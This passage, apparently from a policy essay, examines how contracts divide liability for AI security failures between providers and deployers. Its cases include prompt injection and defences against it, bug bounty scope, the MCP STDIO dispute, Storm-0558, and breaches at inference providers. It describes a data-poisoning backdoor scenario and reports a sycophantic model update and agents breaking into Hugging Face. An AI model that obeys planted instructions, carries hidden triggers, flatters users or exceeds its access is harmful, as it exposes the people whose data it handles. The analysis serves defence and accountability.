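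If the provider kept to its contract, it owes nothing. This is the most likely outcome, because the provider never promised that the model would resist hidden instructions. The insurer could argue that OpenAI's service did not match its documentation, but it would have to find a statement there that the incident contradicted.

Suppose instead that the provider broke the contract through ordinary carelessness. The contract usually excludes lost profit, and the cap limits recovery of the remaining $3 million to $200,000. The insurer bears the other $3.8 million, or 95% of the loss. Under OpenAI's terms, gross negligence would remove both the cap and the exclusion of lost profits, so the insurer could try to recover the full $4 million, but gross negligence is hard to prove. Anthropic's general terms have no such exception, though its limits apply only as far as the law permits.

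The insurer could have to pay more than its own losses. If the claimants also sue Anthropic, and the case costs $500,000 to defend and settle, Anthropic could argue that the claims relate to data the insurer supplied. If that argument succeeded, the insurer would have to cover that cost too, and the cap wouldn't limit it. The insurer wouldn't have to pay to the extent that the claims arise from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or violation of the law, but lawyers could dispute whether supplying a model that is easy to manipulate counts as either.

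For comparison, suppose an author sues the insurer for $2.4 million because the assistant's letters copied copyrighted text. If the insurer has met the conditions, the provider pays the full amount. For the same fees, the insurer is fully protected against this fault in the model but almost unprotected against another.

A loss like this would fit the suspicion that providers leave customers with the residual risk. It is weaker evidence that AI vendors have done anything unusual, since software contracts commonly capped liability based on a year's fees long before AI. The caps also let customers pay less. A provider that had to cover a $4 million leak for every customer paying $200,000 would have to charge much more, and a company that uses the model only to draft advertisements would be paying for the insurer's risk.

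OpenAI's terms for the US government omit the customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI. They keep the liability cap but add exceptions for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence. This shows that OpenAI can do business without the customer's indemnity, but it isn't clear proof that a powerful buyer can bargain, because US law restricts federal agencies from making open-ended promises to pay.

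### Why should customers carry so much of the work?

Customers control the permissions and the data, which largely determine how much damage an attack can do. In CoSAI's example, the attacker could extract personal data only because someone had connected the chatbot to it. The model provider had no part in that decision and may not have known about it. If the insurer lets its assistant open only the claim it is working on, the hidden instruction exposes one person's medical file instead of 4,000. Few measures available to a model provider would reduce the loss as much for so little money, so by Calabresi's test the insurer is the cheapest cost avoider for this part of the risk.

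A clear division of responsibility also prevents gaps. CoSAI describes how the response to an incident stalls when the model provider blames the customer's settings, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team cites the model's limits. Meanwhile, data may still be leaking. A company that has assigned responsibility for each component in advance knows whom to call, and in doing so it may discover that nobody was monitoring the assistant's outgoing email. CoSAI doesn't measure how much time this saves, but the claim is plausible. It holds even when the division is unfair, because an unfair division is still safer than one that leaves some components unassigned.

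The contracts also give providers some duties. OpenAI gives customers its latest independent audit reports once a year if they ask. It also notifies customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. This clause partly fills the gap that Google's and Databricks' frameworks leave around model changes. The insurer might still struggle to use it, because a model that starts rejecting valid claims may not count as a loss of functionality under the contract.

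The defence is less convincing for agents. CoSAI sensibly moves accountability towards developers and platform providers as agents become more autonomous, because users no longer approve each step. OpenAI is a founding member of CoSAI, but its service terms of November 2026 make users responsible for its agents' actions, for the content users share and for supervising the agents to a degree that suits the task. The terms don't reduce this responsibility as the agent becomes more autonomous. An organisation that followed CoSAI's framework would therefore expect to share accountability for a highly autonomous agent with OpenAI, but under the contract it would carry that accountability alone.

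Customers' control over permissions is a good reason to give them much of the work, but a weaker reason to make them bear the whole loss. CoSAI identifies four parties that could each have prevented or reduced the leak from the chatbot, and each needs to bear some of the loss. A contract could follow CoSAI's division more closely without making the provider pay for everything. For example, the provider could agree to lift its liability cap if it knew of a serious weakness and left it out of the model card. The provider could avoid the added liability by disclosing the weakness, and the customer would learn about it before connecting its data.

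## Who should answer for prompt injection and other model flaws?

A contract that lifted the provider's liability cap for undisclosed weaknesses would rarely help with prompt injection, because the weakness is public knowledge. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists the failure to distinguish input from instructions as a separate threat. Who should reduce the risk, and who should pay for the attacks that still succeed, depends on why the flaw persists and what the provider and the customer can each do about it.

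### Why can't a model tell instructions from data?

When the insurer's assistant handles a claim, the model receives the insurer's standing instructions, the claims handler's request and the contents of the claimant's PDF as one continuous text. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nothing in this process limits which parts of the text can act as instructions. The insurer can label the PDF as data, but the label is itself more text, and the model has learned to follow it only most of the time.

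Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. A well-written website prevents this by sending the database its command and the user's entry separately, so the database can never treat the entry as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in the agency's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this fix doesn't work for language models, because they can't receive instructions and data separately. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

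Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't solve the problem either. A claimant's letter may ask the insurer to send future payments to a new bank account, and a useful assistant has to notice that request and pass it on without obeying it. Whether to follow an instruction or only report it depends on context, which a model will sometimes misjudge.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that has special permissions and uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, since no product will remove the risk. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the task without a language model. A company that sells models has little reason to say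 so. But the NCSC, which has nothing to sell, agrees with vendors that a provider is being realistic when it refuses to guarantee a model against prompt injection.

### What can providers and deployers do?

Researchers are trying to detect planted instructions, mark outside content more clearly, and train models to give genuine instructions priority. David C sees all of these methods as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. These methods have still greatly reduced the failure rate.

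Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute to measure how often prompt injection succeeds in 19 scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against its Claude Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even after 100 attempts.

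If the insurer received 100 documents with planted instructions a year, each as effective as the average attack in that test, Opus 4.6 would follow the instructions in about 18 of them a year, and Mythos Preview would do so once every ten years.

Later models have kept most of this gain or added to it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, the company releases these models in two forms, and Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the June system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Fable 5.1 and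 Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, notes a further improvement but gives no figure.

The coding percentages come from a different test, so they aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. Benchmarks measure the attacks their designers thought of, and a patient attacker may find others. Anthropic's standard terms also don't promise that a model will perform as well for a customer as it did in testing.

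No provider can bring the failure rate to zero, but if one model fails 18% of the time and another fails 0.1% of the time on the same test, the first model's provider can't blame all of its failures on the nature of language models. The deployer may have chosen the weaker model because it was cheaper, which would be reasonable if the deployer knew both rates. Published failure rates therefore help deployers more than a general warning that prompt injection exists.

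The deployer's main task is to decide what a misled model can do. David C recommends ordinary software limits that work even when the model has been misled, and repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the insurer's assistant reads a claimant's PDF, it should be able to do only what the claimant could do. A claimant can look up their own claim but can't approve it or open anyone else's, so the hidden instruction would fail even if the model followed it.

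This rule takes staff time, as does leaving every payment to a person, but it needs no help from the provider. Filters are weaker because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. David C also advises logging the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed requests can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

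### Which flaws do vendors accept as theirs?

Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which tells outside researchers which flaws they may report and how. Some run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. A company that calls a flaw "in scope" accepts it as a security problem in its own product, so these policies are evidence of which flaws vendors take responsibility for.

Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh examined the policies of 264 AI vendors for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). They took the companies from nine product categories maintained by the research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where websites list security contacts. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

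The researchers then counted how often those 48 policies placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. Each denominator in the table is the number of mentions of that flaw, so it is much smaller than the number of vendors.

| Type of flaw | In scope | All mentions | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of system security, such as access to other customers' data | 29 | 32 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
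| Data poisoning | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented or false answers) | 1 | 7 | 14% |

For hallucination, the study's introduction gives 17%, but one mention in seven is 14%.

Vendors that mention prompt injection usually accept reports about it, although it is among the hardest flaws to fix and a company looking for an excuse could easily call it unavoidable. This doesn't fit the simplest complaint against vendors, that they treat every weakness in a model as the customer's problem. Model providers, which are closest to the flaw, are also the most forthcoming. About half of them mention AI risks in their policies, and only 8% have no reporting channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science platforms.

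Vendors mostly seem to ask whether an attack harms someone other than the attacker. Prompt injection can do so by exposing a stranger's data. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only "a user's own session", and another policy accepts an AI flaw only if it changes a victim's account or data. This test is sensible for a security team, but it leaves out people outside the conversation, such as someone a user defrauds with a jailbroken model's help.

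Self-interest explains part of the pattern. Vendors nearly always include model extraction in scope, where they are the victims. They mostly exclude false or harmful answers, which can embarrass them and are expensive to reduce. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that the researchers linked to vendors in their sample, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, because journalists notice offensive output more easily than a quietly repaired leak.

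The 71% also represents only ten policies that accept prompt injection, or about 4% of the 264 vendors. The other vendors don't necessarily refuse such reports. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has fixed a prompt-injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. But a researcher who finds such a flaw can't know how a vendor will respond if its policy doesn't cover AI, and may not know whether to tell the company that built the application or the one that trained the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model provider or disclose whose model they use. Otherwise, a report can fall into what *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a research report published at Oxford, calls a potential accountability gap.

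OpenAI gives a different reason for excluding model flaws from its bounty, saying they "cannot be fixed directly". It accepts reports of them through another channel, without a reward. Piao and colleagues read this, together with similar wording from Google, as an admission that vendors sell products they can never completely repair. They expect defenders to buy add-on filters, as happened with ordinary software. That prediction fits well with the suspicion that commercial interests shape vendors' frameworks, but it also follows from the technology, even if no vendor wants it.

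AI vendors can accept a flaw privately without warning their customers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to take over AI agents from all three companies and obtain access keys. Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, so customers on older versions weren't told they were at risk. The companies would still appear responsible in a count of disclosure policies.

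### Was the Model Context Protocol's default a design flaw?

In April 2026, a security company and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether a dangerous feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was a flaw. Anthropic created MCP, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, in late 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports that Anthropic donated it to a body under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted MCP.

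An application that uses MCP connects to small programs called servers, which each provide a tool or a data source. In the local mode, called STDIO, the application starts the server on the same computer by running a command stored in its settings. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that MCP's official software libraries run this command without checking that it starts an MCP server. Anyone who can change the setting can therefore run programs on that computer. OX says it did this on six live commercial platforms. Its list of affected products has ten entries, three of which had been patched when the report was published.

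The scale is less certain than the headline makes it sound. OX counted about 7,000 publicly reachable servers. The figure of 200,000 is an upper estimate, and 150 million is the number of downloads. Most people who downloaded the software may never have exposed the setting to strangers.

OX wanted the libraries to run only approved commands or only servers declared in advance. It argued that either change would protect every product built on the libraries, and that otherwise thousands of developers would each have to find and fix the problem. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers said, as quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

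Anthropic called the behaviour expected and told OX that it wasn't a valid vulnerability because a user has to approve the change to the settings. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, also quotes Anthropic as calling the design "a secure default". OX says Anthropic left it to developers to clean up any input that reaches the setting.

The best technical argument for Anthropic's position is in the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. A local server is a program, and a malicious one can do harm once someone starts it. Checking that a command launches a genuine MCP server would therefore stop careless attackers but not those who write a genuine server with a harmful purpose. The policy warns that the local mode "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't confine the programs it starts, so anyone who wants to run them with reduced permissions has to enforce the limits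 themselves.

Ben Hirschberg (2026), chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, adds in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* that developers' computers are full of tools that run commands from a settings file, including Git, npm and Jupyter. He accepts OX's findings but says the important difference between such tools is how strictly they require the user's permission. On that measure, MCP is in the middle. Popular applications prompt the user to approve each MCP server, while one common feature of the code editor VS Code runs a project's startup command with no prompt. Hirschberg also doubts that a list of approved commands would work, because some ordinary commands exist to run other programs. One of the products OX lists had this safeguard, and it failed for that reason.

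Anthropic's argument about user approval suits a programmer sitting at a laptop but fits poorly with a public web application, where a stranger may supply the command that runs on somebody else's computer. It also failed for Windsurf, the only one of the AI code editors that OX could attack without any action by the user. The other editors at least had an approval step.

All ten entries on OX's list concern products built with MCP. This supports Anthropic's position, since the developers of those products let untrusted input reach a setting that runs programs. But when this many teams make the same mistake with the same library, the library is probably too easy to misuse, which supports OX's position.

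Other companies gave OX similar answers. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, said application authors were responsible for checking input, and the makers of Cursor and FastMCP called the behaviour intended. flyingpenguin takes the agreement as a sign of shallow thinking about threats. It could equally mean that several competent teams reached the same view, or that none of them wanted to do the work of fixing it. Google, however, acknowledged a known issue in its Gemini command-line tool but did not plan to fix it soon. That is harder to defend than calling the behaviour intended, because Google accepted that there was a problem.

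OX and Hirschberg's employer both sell security products, so both had a reason to describe the danger in terms of their own business. OX announced new features to detect this problem when it published its research, and Hirschberg's article ends with a recommendation to monitor running programs. But OX had also repeatedly asked Anthropic for a fix at the source, which would have reduced the need for its new features. OX's commercial interest explains the large numbers in its headline better than it explains that request.

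After the report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with the local mode, according to ITPro. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires an application that offers one-click installation of a local server to show the user the full command, identify it as dangerous and get explicit approval. The document only recommends running the server in a confined environment.

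Nik Kale, who builds agent systems with MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the protocol's July 2026 revision also shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers. For example, MCP no longer has sessions of its own, so a server that needs to remember a user's earlier requests issues its own reference number. Under the guidance, the server's developer has to make sure that nobody else can use that number. The revision also made MCP easier to run at scale, so the shift may be a side effect of a sensible engineering choice.

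### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

Calabresi's test, which places a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, gives different answers for different flaws.

Suppose first that someone has poisoned the training data so that a certain phrase makes the model omit signs of fraud from its summaries. Only the provider can reduce this flaw. The insurer's assistant only writes summaries, so the insurer has no permissions to restrict. Testing won't help unless the insurer happens to try the phrase, and having staff read every file in full would remove the reason for using the assistant. The provider can vet its data once for all its customers, so it should bear this loss, although under the standard contracts it would pay little or nothing.

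The insurer, rather than the provider, should bear the losses if it lets the assistant approve payments of up to $10,000 without human review. Even a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts will eventually approve a fraudulent claim, and the insurer decides how much one failure can cost. It could require a person's approval above $500, whereas the provider doesn't know about the limit and can't change it. This holds only if the insurer could find out how often the model fails. A provider that hides a high failure rate deprives the insurer of information it needed to set the limit.

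Reducing the harm from most prompt injection takes work by both the model provider and the customer. Suppose the insurer receives 100 hostile documents a year, the model obeys 2% of them, and each successful attack costs $50,000. Better training would lower the rate to 0.4% and cost the provider $2,000 per customer. Restricting the assistant's access to files would lower the damage from each successful attack to $5,000 and cost the insurer $4,000.

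| Who takes precautions | Expected loss per year | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Provider only | $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| Insurer only | $10,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| Both | $2,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |

Someone applying the test to choose a single party would choose the insurer, because $14,000 is less than $22,000. But that choice wastes $6,000 a year compared with the best result because, as in the earlier filter example, a party that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to take its own precaution.

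Sharing the loss can lead both the insurer and the provider to take precautions. Once both precautions are in place, dropping the access restrictions would add $18,000 to the expected loss, so the insurer will keep paying $4,000 for them if it bears more than about 22% of losses. Dropping the training would add $8,000, so the provider will keep paying $2,000 for it if it bears more than 25%. Both will therefore keep their precautions under any split that leaves the insurer with between about 22% and 75% of losses, a range wide enough that courts and negotiators wouldn't need to find the perfect split.

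Current contracts are close to one extreme. In the earlier example of the $4 million leak, the provider paid at most 5% of the loss, even after breaking its contract through ordinary carelessness. In the present example, a provider responsible for 5% of the loss would save only $400 in losses by spending $2,000.

Yet Anthropic sharply reduced its models' failure rate under contracts of this kind. Companies won't trust an agent with their email or payments if strangers can easily take control of it, so a provider that wants to sell agents has a strong reason to fix the flaw even if it never pays for a leak. This incentive is the best argument against a large shift in liability. But it works only if customers can compare failure rates, and it does less for the insurer's claimants.

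Both sides should also share responsibility in the MCP dispute. The maintainers of the official libraries could make the default safer once, and every product that adopted the new version would benefit. Application developers know whether strangers can reach their settings, and the maintainers can't. A fair division would have the libraries refuse unapproved commands by default and make any developer who switches off that protection answer for the result. Some existing products would break, and the list of approved commands would be imperfect. But David C credits "better defaults" with part of the decline in SQL injection, after a decade in which websites leaked data because too few developers protected them on their own.

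## What happens to customers when the provider itself is breached or cut off?

A company that uses AI can limit what a misled model does, but it has much less protection against a failure inside its provider. The best-documented example involves email, not AI. In May and June 2023, hackers used a key stolen from Microsoft to read mailboxes at 22 organisations. The breach did not result from anything those organisations had done. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts.

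### How did one stolen key open business mailboxes?

When an employee logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, an identity system checks the password and any second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. It then issues a token, a digital pass that the employee's browser shows to the mail service from then on. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever made the token had the secret key, but not that Microsoft made it.

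The hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, had obtained a signing key from 2016. The key let the group make a token for any user. Passwords and phone codes didn't stop the group because it skipped the login where Microsoft checks them.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Business accounts had a separate identity system with its own keys. Customers had asked for one place where software could look up the valid keys of both systems, and Microsoft provided it without adequately updating the code that tells the two kinds of key apart. As a result, Exchange Online accepted business-account tokens signed with a consumer key. An attacker with the stolen key could use this flaw to open almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

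The key should no longer have worked by 2023, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It also had no system to alert staff to aging keys.

Even perfect staff training and laptop security would not have stopped a token made with Microsoft's own key. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They reached 503 related personal accounts in addition to the 22 organisations, and their victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. Microsoft believes the group limited itself to avoid detection. The same key could have given access to some of Microsoft's other cloud applications.

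### The log that cost extra

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the US State Department. On 15 June 2023, the department's security staff noticed something odd in its mail systems. The next day, a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts about unusual mailbox access. The rule relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The department had paid for one, but few, if any, of the other victims had.

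Businesses faced a similar choice. *Microsoft's latest email hack* (Foley, 2023) reports that the plan that included the log cost $57 per user per month before discounts, compared with $36 for the next plan down. The more expensive plan made up only about 12% of Microsoft's base in the year to June 2022. At those prices, upgrading would have cost an insurer with 1,000 employees $252,000 a year. The upgrade also included other security tools, so this figure overstates the cost of the log alone.

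Victims without the premium log had trouble finding out what had happened. Microsoft initially told the Commerce Department that the hackers had first accessed its data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft could switch the premium log on for known victims, but it couldn't recover entries it had never collected. In Britain, the NCSC spent two days gathering victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice wrongly suggested that tokens had been stolen from phones, and the victims had no premium log to check this against.

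Senator Ron Wyden likened Microsoft's charge for security logs to selling a car and billing separately for seatbelts and airbags, according to SC Magazine's *Email hack prompts call for Microsoft to make security logs free* (2023). There is some case for Microsoft's pricing, because a typical insurer might have paid for the log and still missed the attack. Few organisations with the log analysed it in detail, and the State Department's staff drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access to detect it.

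State's purchase of the log also benefited others, because its alert led Microsoft to identify the 21 other organisations. Each customer will weigh the price against its own risk and ignore the benefit to everyone else, so too few will buy the log. Microsoft, meanwhile, earned money from the log customers needed to detect Microsoft's own failure. This case fits the suspicion about commercial interests more closely than most.

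Within weeks, Microsoft promised to give more customers access to more logs at no extra charge, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft set to expand access to detailed logs*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later announced that all civilian federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the logs regardless of their licence, and that Microsoft would keep logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The speed of the promise suggests that pricing, more than any technical obstacle, had kept the logs from customers.

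### What did the Board conclude, and what did Microsoft change?

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google recorded tokens as it issued them wherever it could, so a forged token would not match any record. Amazon gave each customer's users their own keys, which limits what a thief can open with one stolen key. These descriptions come from Microsoft's competitors, so the comparison may be too favorable to them. Microsoft supplied most of the facts behind the findings about the key, so those findings don't have that weakness.

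Microsoft never established how the group got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation: a system crash had left the key in a file that the hackers later reached. It soon realised it had found no such file containing the key, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. For about six months, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

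In *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, the company's president, Brad Smith (2024), accepted responsibility for every failing in the Board's report. He told Congress that 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and that the company was acting on all of them. It had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security and would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to the results. According to *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into better protected storage and now replaces them automatically.

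Other parts of the programme have taken longer. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and 12 with significant progress. SecurityWeek put the total at 28 in 2025. If that total hasn't changed, ten objectives had yet to reach "significant progress". Microsoft assigned these ratings itself. The Board had also wanted an outside check, with CISA asking the large providers each year which of the recommended practices they used and publishing the answers.

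The Board can't follow this up because it no longer has any members. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed them all in January 2025, in a memo about "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the dismissals cut short an inquiry into Chinese hacking of US telecommunications networks, and that the seats were still empty in November 2026.

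The Board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and the Republican congressman Andrew Garbarino complained that nothing prevented conflicts of interest among its members. Two bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey's bill, described in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), would set up an independent board with the power to demand evidence. A House bill from November would place a similar board inside CISA. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

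### What could go wrong at an AI provider?

An AI provider holds a lot that a group like Storm-0558 would want. In the insurer's case, that could include claim files pasted into prompts, uploaded documents and the access tokens that let the assistant open the insurer's email and database. Someone who stole those tokens could move from the provider into the insurer's own systems. Because many customers use the same model, a bad change to it can affect them all on the same day.

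Four kinds of failure call for different preparations:

| Event | What the customer faces | What it can prepare | Does a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Outsiders read or copy what the provider holds | Send less data, agree on short storage, use narrow access tokens that expire quickly | No, since another company then holds the data |
| Outage | The service stops for hours or days | A manual procedure, a tested backup | Yes, if it doesn't depend on the same cloud |
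| Corrupted or faulty update | The service runs, but the model behaves differently | A fixed model version, tests before each change | Yes, once the customer notices |
| Withdrawal | The provider or a government ends access | Prompts, test cases and records stored where another model can use them | Only if the same decision doesn't affect it |

### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

The closest parallel to Storm-0558 came to light in November 2026. Researchers at the security company Dragos had sent about two million prompts to popular AI services, each containing unique fake login details, so any attempt to use them would show that someone had read the prompt. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test exposed months of prompt theft. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Dragos* that none of the three hacked companies knew about the intruders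 until Dragos told them, although the earliest break-in dated from mid-July.

Inference providers are companies that run models for others. Many customers reach them through OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that, after the incidents were found, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 of the connections it offers. The label means that a provider doesn't routinely store prompts after answering them, which gives little protection against an intruder who reads them as they arrive. OpenRouter said it had notified customers who might be affected, but by 1 December it hadn't publicly named the three providers.

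Dragos sells security services, so it gains from publicity about breaches, but its fake credentials are hard evidence, and customers can copy the method. The insurer could put a fake password in some of its prompts and nowhere else, then watch for anyone who tries it. This requires nothing from the provider, whereas the State Department's alert depended on a log that only Microsoft could supply.

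Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the hackers took billing information, datasets and "secrets", credentials that give people or programs access to other systems. Fireworks said the first breach affected a limited number of accounts. Notion, a workplace software company and one of the affected customers, says it heard from Fireworks on 2 November, almost four weeks after Fireworks discovered the first breach and ten days after the second began. Notion disconnected Fireworks and deleted its data there, which protects it from further theft but can't recover anything already taken.

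Customers' data can also leak through a supplier's supplier. *OpenAI Discloses Mixpanel Hack, Highlighting Risks in Third-Party Data Security* (Willing, 2025) reports that in November 2025 an attacker exported data about some of OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. A year later, a breach at OpenCode's Console put customers' API keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at risk, according to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026). Those customers could limit the damage by cancelling the old keys and issuing new ones, whereas users of Exchange Online could not have cancelled Microsoft's signing key.

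### Outages and bad updates

AI services also fail without an attacker. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed for many users for much of the day. Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide in November 2026, and at the worst point more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding. Hanson reports that Microsoft attributed the failure to a hidden defect from a July fix, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already being offline for an unrelated reason. An assistant that reads and answers claims by email would have been of little use during that failure, even if its model was working. A backup therefore has to cover the services around the model as well as the model.

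A faulty update is harder to notice than an outage because the service keeps responding. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. An insurer's assistant that agrees too readily with users could approve doubtful claims for weeks before the insurer noticed a pattern.

An attacker could also corrupt an update on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. If the agents had altered a popular model, customers who download new versions automatically would have installed the altered version.

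Digital signatures wouldn't necessarily have warned them. VentureBeat describes an attack in May 2026 that produced 84 malicious software files with valid proof of origin, because the attackers had used the genuine publishing system. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that intruders had compromised two employees' devices and taken credentials from its code repositories. OpenAI revoked the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine and required users to update. The model signatures that CoSAI asks for would also fail to reveal corruption that happened before signing. Staying on a fixed version and testing the next one before switching helps more, except against malicious behavior that appears only in response to a hidden trigger.

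### Nineteen days without a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, Just Security notes. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order shut the models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Access returned on 1 July, Lawfare reported in October. Customers lost both models for 19 days even though Anthropic's systems were working.

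Customers had little warning. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that ten days before the order, the White House had set up a voluntary review of advanced models and expressly denied that it was creating a licensing requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented. Even though they could hardly have planned for this particular order, customers could have prepared for losing access to a model.

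Because the order covered only two models, a customer that had already tested an older Anthropic model could have switched to it. Switching to another US company's newest model was less certain. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organisations because of government pressure. Two suppliers under one government can therefore become unavailable in the same month. In Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said that customers abroad would now find it harder to commit to American AI.

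Downloading a model's weights gives a customer the strongest protection against being cut off, since nobody can switch the model off remotely. But the customer then has to run and secure it, and may have to accept a weaker model.

### Do vendors want customers to be able to leave?

The main frameworks cover breaches better than the withdrawal of a service, which Google and Databricks leave out. The incident notice that CoSAI asks for would have helped Notion, but CoSAI's uptime requirement doesn't help customers when a government forbids the provider to offer a service.

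A company that sells only its own models gains nothing by telling customers to keep a competitor's model ready as a backup, but a platform that hosts many models does. Databricks' gateway, for example, makes it easier to replace a model, but the customer then depends on the gateway, and Databricks has less reason to explain how to replace the gateway itself.

Services such as OpenRouter also make it easy to change models, but they let more companies see the prompts. The insurer would do better to approve one alternative provider in advance and send it no real claims until it is needed. Even this costs money, because if checking the assistant on one model takes two months, checking it on another might take nearly as long, and the insurer would have to repeat some of that work whenever either model changed. For an assistant that only drafts letters, having staff write them for 19 days may be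 cheaper.

### Would customers be safer on their own?

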